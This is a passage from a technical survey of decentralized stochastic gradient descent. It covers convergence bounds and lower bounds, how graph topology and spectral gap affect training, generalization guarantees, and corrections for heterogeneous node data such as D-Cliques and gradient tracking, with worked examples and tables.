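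The structure is the same, but every term falls faster. The network-independent term falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T, the disagreement term as 1/T², and the effect of the starting point exponentially. For identical data, the disagreement term drops below the network-independent one after about n · (L/μ) · (1 − p)/p rounds. This is 15L/μ rounds on the 8-node ring and 146L/μ on the 16-node ring, and on large rings the number grows as n³ instead of n⁷. The effect of the starting point must also become small, which takes on the order of L/(μp) rounds times a logarithm.

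Koloskova and colleagues proved that better analysis can't remove the heterogeneity part. Without noise, D-SGD needs at least on the order of ζ/(p√ε) rounds to reach a squared error of ε on some strongly convex losses, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Their proof uses quadratic losses like those in the three-node example. With a fixed step, the nodes settle at a distance from the minimum proportional to η, so high accuracy requires a small step, which makes the mean move slowly. Other algorithms avoid this limit by correcting for the differences between the nodes' gradients.

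They also checked the result numerically on 25 nodes, tuning the step size to reach each target accuracy in as few rounds as possible. Without noise, the number of rounds grew linearly with 1/√ε, as the theory predicts. The slope was 13.1 times as large for the ring as for the torus, which matches the ratio of the torus's spectral gap (0.276) to the ring's (0.021). With high noise, the ring, the torus and the complete graph all needed about the same number of rounds. The bound therefore describes both regimes well for simple quadratic losses.

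### Lower bounds and the methods that match them

The theorem guarantees a convergence rate for D-SGD but doesn't rule out a faster method on the same graph. *Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks* showed in 2017 that, for strongly convex losses without noise, some problems require a number of exchanges proportional to √(L/(μγ)) · ln(1/ε), where γ is that paper's normalised gap. Lu and De Sa (2020), in *Optimal Complexity in Decentralized Training*, studied the same question for noisy gradients and non-convex losses.

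Their lower bound covers any method whose nodes learn about the loss only from their own gradients and their neighbours' messages, including SGD with momentum and Adam. The proof builds a loss whose parameters form a chain. A gradient gives no information about the next parameter in the chain until the previous one has moved away from zero. Lu and De Sa split the chain between distant nodes, so progress has to wait for messages to cross the graph. For any chosen diameter D, they obtain a graph and a loss on which every such method needs at least the order of

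LF₀σ²/(nε²) + LF₀D/ε

rounds, with one gradient per node per round, to bring the expected gradient down to length √ε. The first part matches D-SGD's square-root term, so no method can improve on its rate over long runs. The second part is the travel time of information.

If the nodes communicate only by gossip with one fixed matrix, 1/√δ replaces D, where δ is the spectral gap. Written as an error after T rounds, the lower bound is

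√(Lσ²F₀/(nT)) + LF₀/(T√δ)

The lower bound has no cube-root term and depends on the square root of the gap δ. Lu and De Sa proved it for nodes in a line, but a line of n nodes gives only one value of the gap. *Revisiting Optimal Convergence Rate for Smooth and Non-convex Stochastic Decentralized Optimization* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to almost all values using ring lattices, which join each node to its k nearest neighbours around a circle. Varying k moves the graph from a ring to a complete graph while the diameter stays proportional to 1/√δ. This result concerns the worst graph and loss for a given gap, so a particular graph with that gap may allow faster training.

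The table compares the transient phase from D-SGD's upper bound with the transient phase of n/δ implied by the lower bound. Both assume identical data and are given in units of LF₀/σ², ignoring constants.

| Graph | Nodes | Spectral gap | D-SGD's upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 8 | 0.195 | 1,730 | 41 |
| Ring | 16 | 0.051 | 340,000 | 315 |
| Ring | 64 | 0.0032 | 6.3 billion | 20,000 |
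| Hypercube | 16 | 0.4 | 1,300 | 40 |
| Hypercube | 64 | 0.286 | 284,000 | 224 |

Lu and De Sa gave two algorithms that close the gap. DeFacto matches their general lower bound up to a constant, but it relies on a centralised protocol over the graph. DeTAG uses only gossip and matches the lower bound for gossip algorithms up to a logarithmic factor. It combines accelerated gossip with gradient tracking, in which nodes also exchange running estimates of the network's average gradient. The extended journal version, *Decentralized Learning*, adds guarantees for momentum and decreasing step sizes.

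Yuan and colleagues found that tracking isn't necessary. Their method, MG-DSGD, changes only the schedule of D-SGD. Each node computes R gradients at the same parameters, averages them, takes one step, and then runs R rounds of accelerated gossip. MG-DSGD uses as much communication per gradient as D-SGD and half as much as DeTAG.

The schedule works because setting R to about 1/√δ times a logarithmic factor makes the averaging nearly exact. The method then behaves like data-parallel SGD with nR gradients per update and T/R updates. The noise term depends on their product, nT, so it doesn't change. The other term, LF₀ divided by the number of updates, becomes LF₀R/T, which matches the lower bound's LF₀/(T√δ) up to the logarithmic factor. Heterogeneity affects the rate only through that factor.

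In training, the improvement was small. Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on a ring of eight GPUs with R = 2, giving each the same number of gradients. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, MG-DSGD reached 76.64% accuracy and D-SGD 76.23%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, with very different data at each node, the figures were 59.4% and 58.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that a large improvement in the bound need not produce a visible improvement in the trained model's accuracy. It doesn't contradict the theory, because it used only eight nodes, and final accuracy after hundreds of passes through the data is a poor measure of a transient phase.

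Linear speedup is also possible with one-way links. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) proves a lower bound for matrices whose rows sum to one but columns need not. The bound has the same noise term, but its network term also depends on how unequal the nodes' weights become under repeated averaging.

### How many nodes a convex problem can use

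The length of the transient phase determines how long a given network must run. When the amount of data is fixed, so that the nodes can compute only N gradients in total, the reverse question is how many nodes can share the work before accuracy suffers. With n nodes, there are only N/n rounds. *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Eisen, Dorfman and Levy, 2025) studies this question for convex losses, where the error due to noise is of order 1/√N regardless of the number of nodes. The limit is the number of nodes at which another term in the bound exceeds that error.

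Centralised minibatch SGD can use up to about √N nodes. The known bound for D-SGD allows only √δ · N^(1/4) nodes when they all have identical data, and δ · N^(1/4) when their data differ. A near-complete graph does not remove this difference. The disagreement term contains the factor 1 − p, so it vanishes when p is exactly 1, but at p = ½ the limit is still of order N^(1/4).

Eisen and colleagues raised the limit to δ√N with a method called DAT-SGD, in which each node computes its gradients at a running average of its past parameters instead of at the latest ones. After t rounds, adding new parameters to a plain average moves it only about 1/t of the way towards them, so the points at which different nodes compute gradients stay close together. The nodes gossip both the parameters and the running averages, which doubles the traffic per round. The transient phase falls from order n³/δ² to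 n/δ².

*Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) went further with DDA-SGD, which preserves the rate for up to about √δ · N^(3/4) nodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. DDA-SGD accelerates both the optimisation and the gossip, and runs them in parallel. While each node computes a batch of gradients at one point, accelerated gossip prepares the next point. This makes the gradients one step out of date, so the method adjusts the momentum to compensate. The paper also proves a matching lower bound on a line of nodes, for methods whose only randomness comes from the gradients.

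On a ring or torus, the spectral gap shrinks as nodes join, so the usable number of nodes grows much more slowly with N. The last column of the table sets N to a trillion and ignores constants.

| Method | Limit for gap δ | Ring | Torus | Ring, N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SGD, identical data | √δ · N^(1/4) | N^(1/8) | N^(1/6) | 32 |
| DAT-SGD | δ · N^(1/2) | N^(1/6) | N^(1/4) | 100 |
| DDA-SGD | √δ · N^(3/4) | N^(3/8) | N^(1/2) | 32,000 |

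Experiments on artificial least-squares problems agree with this order. In the 2026 paper, every node ran for 100,000 rounds, so larger networks processed more data. D-SGD's final error on a ring still rose from 0.0000048 with 4 nodes to 0.043 with 100. DAT-SGD's error on the ring was lowest at 9 nodes and rose to 0.00067 at 100. DDA-SGD, with the momentum schedule from its theorem, reached an error of 0.0000006 at 100 nodes. On a torus, both newer methods kept improving up to 100 nodes.

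Results on neural networks were less consistent. Eisen and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 8 and 16 nodes. DAT-SGD did better than D-SGD when the nodes held very different data, but worse when the data were nearly identical. The guarantee for DDA-SGD covers only convex losses, and choosing its settings requires knowing the spectral gap, the noise level and the distance to the solution, or valid bounds on them. The network term in its theorem has a constant of 2¹⁷, about 131,000, so for a modest N the guarantee may allow far fewer nodes than the table suggests.

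## Why does a sparse graph often cost less than the theory predicted?

For a 16-node ring whose nodes all draw on the same data, the bound in the previous section gives a transient phase of 340,000 × LF₀/σ² rounds. But in experiments with shared or randomly shuffled data, rings have often needed about as many passes through the data as complete graphs. An upper bound can be correct and still far too pessimistic, and later work has found several places where this bound is too pessimistic.

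### The experiments

Lian and colleagues trained a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with machines connected in a ring and a constant step size. A single machine took about 80 passes through the data to reach a training loss of 0.2. With 4, 8 and 16 machines, each machine took about 20, 10 and 5 passes, which is almost exactly linear speedup. In the 16-machine run, each machine also had a link to the one farthest from it. Their theorem guarantees linear speedup on a ring of n machines with shared data only after on the order of n⁹ rounds. For 8 machines that is 134 million rounds, ignoring constants, whereas ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take at most 500,000.

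Luo, Lin and colleagues (2019) reported the same mismatch in *Hop*, a paper on decentralised training with machines of unequal speed. Progress per iteration did not differ significantly between graphs, even when their spectral gaps were very different.

Neglia, Xu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Decentralized gradient methods* that the linear-speedup theorem doesn't explain these results. Under the theorem, the graph stops mattering only after many rounds and with a shrinking step size, but in the experiments the curves for different graphs lay close together from the start, with constant step sizes.

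### How much the gradients differ

Older bounds for convex losses contain a graph term proportional to ηE/(1−ρ), where 1−ρ is the spectral gap and E is the total squared size of the nodes' stochastic gradients. This term is large whenever the gradients are large. But if all nodes computed the same gradient, they would never drift apart, whatever its size. Neglia and colleagues replaced the term with one that, over a long run, approaches

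2ηH√E′ · (1 − α + α/(1−ρ))

Here E′ is the total squared deviation of the nodes' gradients from their average, and H bounds the size of the gradients once sampling noise is averaged out. E′ is much smaller than E when the nodes hold similar data and use large minibatches. If the minibatches are small, noise makes up most of E, so H² is much smaller than E. The factor α is at most 1 and reflects that only part of the disagreement lies in the slowest pattern.

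Neglia and colleagues measured these quantities for randomly split data. The new graph term was 12 to 63 times smaller than the old one for linear regression on CT scans, and 3 to 5 times smaller for neural networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They then rescaled the bounds to touch the measured curve for the complete graph, so that they could compare when each bound would predict a visible difference between a ring and a complete graph. They defined a visible difference as 10% of the total fall in loss during training.

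| Task, 16 nodes | Old bound | New bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, minibatch of 500 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 260 | Not within 1,190 iterations |
| CIFAR-10, minibatch of 128 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 20 | Not within 1,040 iterations |

The new bound is closer to the measurements but still too pessimistic, partly because α accounts only for how much each pattern shrinks in its first round of averaging. After that, the bound treats every pattern as fading at the slowest rate. The measured values of α reduced the bound by a factor of only about 1.5, and the term still grows as 1/(1−ρ). The analysis also assumes bounded gradients, which the proof in the previous section didn't need.

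The choice of graph did affect training in one of their experiments, where each of ten nodes held the images of a single digit. The ring fell behind the complete graph by the 10% margin after 100 iterations.

### Larger steps and effective neighbours

Neglia and colleagues' step-size rule gave the same value for every graph when the data were split at random. In *Beyond spectral gap*, Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2022) tuned the step size separately for each graph and found that much of the benefit of averaging comes from being able to take larger steps. The standard proof implies the opposite because it caps the step size at order p/L, which goes to zero as a ring grows.

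They demonstrated the effect on a problem they could solve exactly. The loss is ½‖x‖², and a node's stochastic gradient is d(dᵀx), where d is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. The noise vanishes at the minimum, roughly as it does for a neural network large enough to fit all its training data. Write ν for the dimension of x plus 2, which measures the noise. For a node training alone, each round reduces the expected squared distance from the minimum by the fraction

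r = 1 − (1−η)² − (ν−1)η²

Exact averaging over n nodes divides the last term by n. This reduces the effect of noise, so the best step size rises from 1/ν to n/(n+ν−1).

When ν = 100, the best step size for a single node is η = 0.01, which reduces its squared error by 1% per round. If 32 nodes average exactly and use the same step size, the reduction only doubles to 2%, but with their own best step size of 0.244 it rises to 24%. For 32 nodes on a ring with weights of 1/3, solving the paper's formula gives a best step size of about 0.057 and a reduction of about 8% per round. The ring is therefore about eight times as fast as a single node, although the cap of p/(5L) in the standard proof would limit its step size to 0.005, half the best step size for a single node.

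The formula for a general graph replaces n with the effective number of neighbours, n_W. To define it, suppose that every node holds a number and in each round multiplies it by √γ, where γ is between 0 and 1, and adds fresh random noise. Without communication, the variance of these numbers settles at some level. If the nodes also average with their neighbours in each round, it settles lower, and n_W is the ratio of the two levels:

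1/n_W = (1−γ) · (1/n) Σₖ λₖ²/(1 − γλₖ²)

The sum runs over all n eigenvalues of W, including the leading 1. The parameter γ determines how long old noise persists. At γ = 0, a node on a 1/3-weight ring benefits only from itself and its two neighbours, so n_W is 3. As γ approaches 1, noise has time to spread over the whole graph, and n_W approaches n. Small steps correspond to γ near 1, so all connected graphs behave alike when the step size is small enough.

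Vogels and colleagues tested the idea by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 32 nodes that shared the data, using a range of graphs and step sizes. The star has a larger spectral gap than the ring, 0.031 against 0.013, but it reached a higher training loss after 2,500 steps and didn't tolerate large step sizes. The effective number of neighbours, n_W, accounts for this, since it is 8.9 for the ring and 2.3 for the star at γ = 0.951, the value that best fitted their results. Across all their graphs, n_W tracked the loss at the best step size much better than the spectral gap did. They also continued training 100 times from one checkpoint, for 100 steps each, and measured the correlations between different nodes' parameters, which closely matched those in the model of persistent noise.

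Because γ was fitted to the outcomes, the experiment shows that one number per task can explain the ranking of graphs, but not that n_W can predict the ranking before training. The paper's convergence theorem covers only convex losses. Under that theorem, if the noise is high enough, D-SGD is as fast as centralised SGD with a number of nodes proportional to n_W, even though distant nodes never come close to agreement.

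Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2023) connected n_W to the shape of the graph in *Beyond spectral gap (extended)*. On a long ring, n_W grows as 1/√(1−γ), and on a two-dimensional grid it grows almost as 1/(1−γ). Noise lasts for about 1/(1−γ) rounds, and in that time it spreads only about 1/√(1−γ) nodes along a ring, like the random walk in the section on gossip.

### Counting every pattern of disagreement

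Neither approach improved the general convergence rate from 2020. Takezawa and colleagues improved it in 2026 under the same assumptions, including for non-convex losses, by using the independence of gradient noise across nodes.

The 2020 proof treats all disagreement as if it lay in the eigenvector pattern that averaging shrinks most slowly, but independent noise can't keep to one pattern. If every node's noise has variance σ², each of the n patterns receives the same expected squared amount, η²σ², in every round. After s rounds of averaging, a fraction λₖ²ˢ of it remains. The total left over from all past rounds is

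η²σ² · (λₖ² + λₖ⁴ + λₖ⁶ + …) = η²σ² · λₖ²/(1−λₖ²)

Adding up the patterns other than the constant one and dividing by n gives a consensus error from noise of η²σ²S, where

S = (1/n) Σₖ₌₂ⁿ λₖ²/(1−λₖ²)

The 2020 bound has (1−p)/p in place of S, which is the largest value of λₖ²/(1−λₖ²) for any pattern. S is essentially the average.

In real training, the gradients also depend on parameters that already disagree, so the noise can't be treated in isolation. Takezawa and colleagues handle this by tracking how much disagreement would remain after k further rounds of averaging, for every k at once. For steps up to p/(5L), they obtain

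Ξ ≤ 3η²σ²S + 24η²ζ²(1−p)/p²

The convergence rate keeps its form, with σ²S replacing σ²(1−p)/p in the cube-root term.

On a ring with weights of 1/3, S is 0.51 for 8 nodes and 11.9 for 100 nodes, while (1−p)/p is 1.84 and 379. A large ring has only a few waves that decay slowly, and its many short waves die out within a few rounds. S therefore grows approximately as n/8, while (1−p)/p grows as n².

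For identical data, the transient phase now ends after n³S² or n/p² rounds, whichever is larger, again in units of LF₀/σ² and ignoring constant factors. The table applies both bounds to graphs with equal weights.

| Graph | Nodes | (1−p)/p | S | Transient phase, 2020 bound | Transient phase, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 8 | 1.84 | 0.51 | 1,730 | 134 |
| Ring | 64 | 155 | 7.4 | 6.3 billion | 14.5 million |
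| Ring | 100 | 379 | 11.9 | 144 billion | 143 million |
| Torus | 64 | 3.53 | 0.44 | 3.3 million | 51,000 |
| Hypercube | 64 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 284,000 | 10,400 |

For large n, the order falls from n⁷ to n⁵ on a ring, from n⁵ to n³ log² n on a torus, and from n³ log² n to n³ on a hypercube. These reductions are large, but 14.5 million rounds for a 64-node ring is still far more than appears necessary in the experiments.

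S also ranks the ring ahead of the star, which matches the order that Vogels and colleagues observed. For 32 nodes, (1−p)/p is 38 for the ring and 15 for the star, so the old bound ranks the star first. S is 3.5 for the ring and 14.3 for the star. The star's value is higher because all but two of its eigenvalues equal 31/32, so almost every pattern fades slowly. The two theories are closely related, because 1/n_W is approximately 1/n + (1−γ)S when γ is near 1.

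### Tests with the spectral gap held fixed

To test S separately from p, Takezawa and colleagues trained on MNIST with 200 nodes that all held the same data, using minibatches of one image. They started from the mixing matrices of a line, a ring and a torus. They kept each matrix's eigenvectors and its two largest eigenvalues in absolute value, and set all the other eigenvalues to a single number. Varying that number changes S but not p. With the step size tuned for each matrix, the final loss rose as S rose. The average loss over three runs had a standard error below 0.00001. They found the same trend on CIFAR-10.

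The result is strong evidence that the spectral gap alone doesn't determine how well D-SGD trains. It doesn't compare practical graphs, though, because changing the eigenvalues this way generally produces a matrix that connects almost every pair of nodes and can have negative weights.

In a second experiment, 25 nodes on ring-based graphs trained a small neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Test accuracy fell as S rose, whether the nodes had similar or different data. The theory doesn't fully explain the fall when the data differed, because S multiplies only the noise.

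### What still depends on the spectral gap

The coefficient of ζ² is still (1−p)/p², because heterogeneity steadily pulls the nodes apart and may do so in the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. This would happen if the nodes on one half of a ring held pictures of cats and those on the other half held pictures of dogs. Takezawa and colleagues regard this dependence as a limitation of D-SGD itself, which agrees with the 2020 lower bound for strongly convex losses. For convex losses, however, only heterogeneity at the minimum matters. This can be zero even when the nodes hold different data, if the model is large enough to fit every node's data perfectly.

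The last term of the rate, LF₀/(pT), hasn't changed either. It produces the n/p² term in the transient phase. On a ring, that term grows as n⁵, so reducing S further wouldn't by itself lower the order of the transient phase.

Both p-dependent terms suggest that training fails as the graph falls apart and p goes to zero. For convex losses and identical data, Takezawa and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Whatever the graph, the average excess loss at x̄ is at most of order

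√(r₀σ²/T) + Lr₀/T

where r₀ is the squared distance from the start to the minimum and σ² is the noise there. All nodes are heading for the same minimum, and averaging can't increase their total squared distance from it. By convexity, the loss at x̄ is no higher than the average of the nodes' losses. The bound therefore holds even if the nodes never communicate, but n doesn't appear in it, so there is no speedup. In practical terms, a very sparse graph may waste the extra nodes, but it has the same guarantee as a single node training alone. Non-convex losses offer no such protection, because separate nodes may settle in different places, and the average of their parameters may be a poor model.

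### The graph and test error

So far the question has been how quickly D-SGD reduces the training loss. A model's error on new data also depends on the generalisation gap, which is its loss on new data minus its loss on the training set. One way to bound this gap is to show that training is stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the trained parameters. The model's loss on that example would then be about the same if the example had not been in the training set.

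Early stability bounds suggested that models trained over sparse graphs generalise worse. *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sun et al., 2021) derived a bound for convex losses with an added term of order T/δ, where δ is the spectral gap. That term doesn't shrink as the training set grows. *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD* (Zhu et al., 2022) gave a bound that stays finite for very sparse graphs but still worsens as connectivity falls.

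Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*, showed that this dependence came from the method of proof. The earlier proofs went through the consensus error, which is small only on a well-connected graph. Le Bars and colleagues instead compare two runs that differ in one of the m examples on one node. In each round, that node draws the changed example with probability 1/m. If no gradient is longer than G, this adds at most 2ηG/m to the expected distance between the two runs. For a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the gradient steps don't otherwise drive the runs apart. Averaging spreads the difference over the network without increasing its total. The generalisation gap is then at most

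2G²ηT/(nm)

on any graph, connected or not. This equals the bound for ordinary SGD on all nm examples. For non-convex losses the bound is slightly weaker than the one for ordinary SGD, but only because D-SGD draws n examples per round instead of one, and it too is independent of the graph. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, extended this kind of analysis to nodes whose successive examples depend on one another.

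Le Bars and colleagues also derived a finer bound for convex losses, in which a sparse graph can even reduce the gap. In their experiments with almost no gradient noise, nodes that never communicated had the smallest gap, while with more noise the graph made little difference. These results don't justify removing links, because the gap compares a node's loss on new data with its loss on the whole network's training set. An isolated node never trains on the other nodes' examples, so they are effectively new data for its model, which can overfit the node's own examples badly and still have a small gap. Low test error also requires a low loss on the combined training set, and the graph affects how many rounds that takes.

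In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, where training had time to finish, the number of machines made little difference to test error. The error was 7.15% with 4 machines, 7.46% with 8 and 7.35% with 16, compared with a published 7.51% for the same network.

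## What goes wrong when nodes hold different data, and what corrects it?

The ζ² term of the general rate still depends on the spectral gap, because differences in data push each node in its own consistent direction from round to round. This problem can occur even with only two nodes and exact gradients.

### A biased resting point

Suppose node 1 has the loss (x − 1)²/2 and node 2 has the loss 3(x + 1)²/2. Their gradients, x − 1 and 3(x + 1), cancel at x = −0.5, which minimises the average loss. When the nodes average their values of x, each gives weight 3/4 to its own value and 1/4 to the other's. The step size η is 0.1.

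Suppose both nodes start at −0.5. The average gradient there is zero, but node 1's own gradient is −1.5 and node 2's is 1.5. Their local steps take them to −0.35 and −0.65, and averaging brings them back only to −0.425 and −0.575. The mean is still −0.5, but in the next round the gradients are −1.425 and 1.275, which no longer cancel, so the mean drifts towards node 1's target. Both nodes moved by 0.075, but node 2's loss has three times the curvature, so its gradient changed three times as much.

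D-SGD therefore leaves the optimum even if it starts there. The nodes settle at about −0.304 and −0.565, with a mean of −0.435. At that point node 1's local step moves it by 0.130 and averaging moves it back by the same amount. Averaging can pull a node back only if its neighbour holds a different value, so two nodes whose own gradients aren't zero can't settle at the same value. With a constant step size this disagreement persists, and when the losses have unequal curvature it causes an error in the mean. In the earlier three-node example all the losses had the same curvature, so the mean was correct.

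With η = 0.01 the mean settles at −0.493, much closer to the optimum, but the nodes approach their resting point more slowly, closing about 2% of the remaining distance per round instead of 19%.

The conflict matters little early in training. If both nodes start at 10, their gradients are 9 and 33, and both move the nodes towards the optimum. Vogels and colleagues saw the same in simulations of 32 nodes whose optima they had moved apart by small random amounts. Training at first looked identical to training with a shared optimum, and the difference appeared only later, so the bias can go unnoticed in a short run.

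### Experiments with uneven classes

In *D-Cliques*, Bellet, Kermarrec and Lavoie (2021) trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 100 simulated nodes. When every node had a representative sample of the digits, a ring and a grid did about as well as a complete graph. They then sorted the images by digit, cut the list into equal pieces and gave each node two pieces, so that most nodes held only two digits. With this split, the ring and the grid converged much more slowly than the complete graph, and accuracy varied widely between nodes.

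Their explanation is that, in a single round on a grid, a node and its four neighbours act like one node with a minibatch five times as large. The combined gradient points in a useful direction if the five nodes hold all ten digits in the right proportions. If they hold only some of the digits, the gradient favours those digits, and the rest of the network can correct it only after many more rounds of averaging.

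Uneven data can slow learning even when averaging is exact. In *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) first compared five graphs of 30 nodes with similar data and found nearly identical learning curves. They then gave every node ten images of the digit 0 and only one node ten images of the digit 1. On complete graphs, where averaging is exact, 100 nodes learned the rare digit more slowly than 30 did, and stretching the 30-node curve by a factor of 3.4 made the two line up. The cause is the objective, which gives each node's loss a weight of 1/n, so a class held by only one node counts for less as the network grows, even if the bias of D-SGD is removed.

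The averaging weights can change how much influence a rare class has. Palmieri and colleagues let each node take a plain average over itself and its neighbours, so node i's long-run influence is proportional to its degree plus one. This is why the three-node line in the section on gossip had influences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. By their analysis, a rare class has more influence when a well-connected node holds its data than when a node at the edge of the network does. A symmetric mixing matrix gives every node equal influence.

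### Choosing neighbours whose data differ

An engineer who controls the links can correct unrepresentative neighbourhoods by connecting nodes whose data complement each other. Bellet and colleagues' graph, D-Cliques, divides the nodes into cliques, groups in which every node is connected to every other, and adds a few links between cliques. Their algorithm starts with random groups of ten, then repeatedly picks two groups and swaps a pair of nodes if the swap brings the groups' class proportions closer to those of the whole network. For 100 nodes, 1,000 attempts took less than six seconds on a laptop.

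The links between cliques introduce a small bias, because a node with an outside neighbour sees that neighbour's classes twice. Bellet and colleagues therefore have nodes average gradients only within their clique, but average parameters with all their neighbours. This made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where momentum had harmed training but improved it once the two averages were separated. Keeping each clique fully connected also mattered on CIFAR-10, where removing 5 of its 45 links badly damaged training. The same removal had no noticeable effect on MNIST.

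With 1,000 nodes, D-Cliques converged almost as fast as a complete graph while using an average of 18.9 links per node instead of 999. Each node sends gradients and parameters separately, so it averages 37.8 messages per round, 96% fewer than if every node sent its parameters directly to every other node. A ring all-reduce computes the same exact average as the complete graph while each node sends less than two full vectors, although it takes 1,998 steps. D-Cliques uses far more bandwidth than an efficient all-reduce, so the argument for it depends on global coordination being slow or unreliable.

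Two papers from 2022 gave this idea a theory. Instead of comparing each node's gradient with the network average, they compare the average over its neighbourhood:

H = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ∇fⱼ(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

*Data-heterogeneity-aware Mixing for Decentralized Learning* (Dandi, Koloskova and colleagues, 2022) calls a bound on H the relative heterogeneity. *Refined Convergence and Topology Learning for Decentralized SGD with Heterogeneous Data* (Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues, 2022) defines neighbourhood heterogeneity in almost the same way but also includes the noise that remains after averaging. If the nodes don't communicate, H is the ordinary heterogeneity, which is at most ζ². One round of averaging reduces it to at most (1 − p)ζ², and a good arrangement can reduce it much further.

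Le Bars and colleagues give the example of a ring of 100 nodes that each estimate the overall mean. Half the nodes have data centred on m and half on −m, and the two kinds alternate around the ring. Each node gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each neighbour, so the two kinds of data balance exactly in every neighbourhood. H is then zero, although ζ² = 4m² can be arbitrarily large. If the two kinds instead occupy opposite halves of the ring, all but four nodes have neighbours only of their own kind, and H is 3.88m². The graph and its spectral gap are the same in both cases.

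Both papers prove convergence rates in which the new measure replaces ζ². But the heterogeneity term still has p in its denominator, so a poorly connected graph still slows convergence unless the data in each neighbourhood is nearly representative of the whole. Takezawa and colleagues expect such measures to bring only a marginal improvement in general.

Le Bars and colleagues also used their measure to develop a method for building graphs. The method starts with no links and adds them in steps, giving each node at most one new incoming and one new outgoing neighbour per step. At each step, it adds the links that most reduce a weighted sum of the mismatch in class proportions and the distance of W from exact averaging. The guaranteed quality after a given number of steps doesn't depend on n, so larger networks don't need more links per node. In a simulation with 100 nodes and ten kinds of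 data, nine neighbours per node were enough to make D-SGD insensitive to heterogeneity.

They then repeated the two-digits-per-node experiment with budgets of 2, 5 and 10 neighbours. On MNIST, D-SGD converged faster on their graph than on random graphs at every budget, and faster than on D-Cliques at budgets of 5 and 10 (two neighbours per node are too few to form cliques). Their graph also did better than a standard well-connected graph with 14 neighbours per node. On CIFAR-10, two neighbours were too few, but ten gave results close to those of a complete graph. They ran D-Cliques without its separate gradient averaging, which Bellet and colleagues had found important on CIFAR-10, so the comparison on that dataset is somewhat unfavourable to D-Cliques.

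Building these graphs requires that any two nodes can be neighbours and that someone knows each node's class proportions, which may themselves be sensitive. Each node's honest neighbours also differ from it, which makes malicious ones harder to spot. Where the links are fixed, Dandi and colleagues instead adjust the link weights during training, using compressed gradients to estimate which weights would make H small. This improved test performance on image and text tasks, but no weights can make a neighbourhood representative if the missing data are several links away.

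### Gradient tracking

Another approach keeps the graph and changes the update. In gradient tracking, each node has a second vector yᵢ, which estimates the gradient of the whole network's loss. At the start, yᵢ is the node's own stochastic gradient gᵢ. A round then has three steps:

1. Each node sends xᵢ and yᵢ to its neighbours and updates its parameters using y in place of its own gradient: xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − η yⱼ).
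2. It computes a new gradient gᵢ′ at the new parameters.
3. It averages the old estimates and adds the change in its own gradient: yᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ + gᵢ′ − gᵢ.

The last step keeps the mean of the yᵢ equal to the mean of the latest gradients. Averaging preserves the sum of the yᵢ, and adding gᵢ′ − gᵢ replaces each node's old gradient in that sum with its new one. Repeated averaging also draws each yᵢ towards the mean.

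To see why the bias disappears, suppose that the gradients are exact and that the parameters and the yᵢ have stopped changing. The gradients are then constant, so step 3 reduces to averaging, and all the yᵢ must be equal. Their common value is the average gradient, which must be zero because otherwise step 1 would keep moving the mean of the parameters. Step 1 then reduces to averaging as well, so the parameters agree. All nodes are therefore at one point where the average gradient is zero, whatever the step size. A node's own gradient no longer has to be zero, because the node uses yᵢ for its update instead.

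The table shows both methods on the two-node example, with η = 0.1 and both nodes starting at the optimum.

| Round | D-SGD, node 1 | D-SGD, node 2 | Tracking, node 1 | Tracking, node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 1 | −0.425 | −0.575 | −0.425 | −0.575 |
| 2 | −0.388 | −0.598 | −0.425 | −0.560 |
| 5 | −0.342 | −0.593 | −0.460 | −0.509 |
| 10 | −0.318 | −0.576 | −0.488 | −0.495 |
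| Limit | −0.304 | −0.565 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The first round of gradient tracking is the same as in plain decentralised SGD, because each node's estimate of the average gradient, yᵢ, still contains only its own gradient. In later rounds the nodes mix these estimates, and tracking corrects the drift caused by their different data.

Koloskova, Lin and Stich, in *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning*, proved that for strongly convex losses tracking reaches an error of ε in about

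σ²/(nμε) + √L·σ/(μc√(pε)) + (L/(μpc)) · ln(1/ε)

rounds, ignoring constants and further logarithms. Heterogeneity doesn't appear. The corresponding bound for D-SGD has an extra term √L·ζ/(μp√ε). With exact gradients, this term dominates at high accuracy. With noisy gradients, the first term eventually overtakes it, so heterogeneity lengthens the transient phase instead. The new quantity c depends on the lowest eigenvalue of W. It is 1 if no eigenvalue is negative, 8/9 for a ring with weights of 1/3, and close to zero if an eigenvalue lies near −1. On graphs where c isn't small, tracking thus removes the heterogeneity term and leaves the other terms of the same order.

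### D² and RelaySum

D², a 2018 method by Tang and colleagues that is also known as exact diffusion, removes the same bias without a second message. Each node remembers its parameters and gradient from the previous round, marked "old" here, and the update is

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (2xⱼ − xⱼ,old − η(gⱼ − gⱼ,old))

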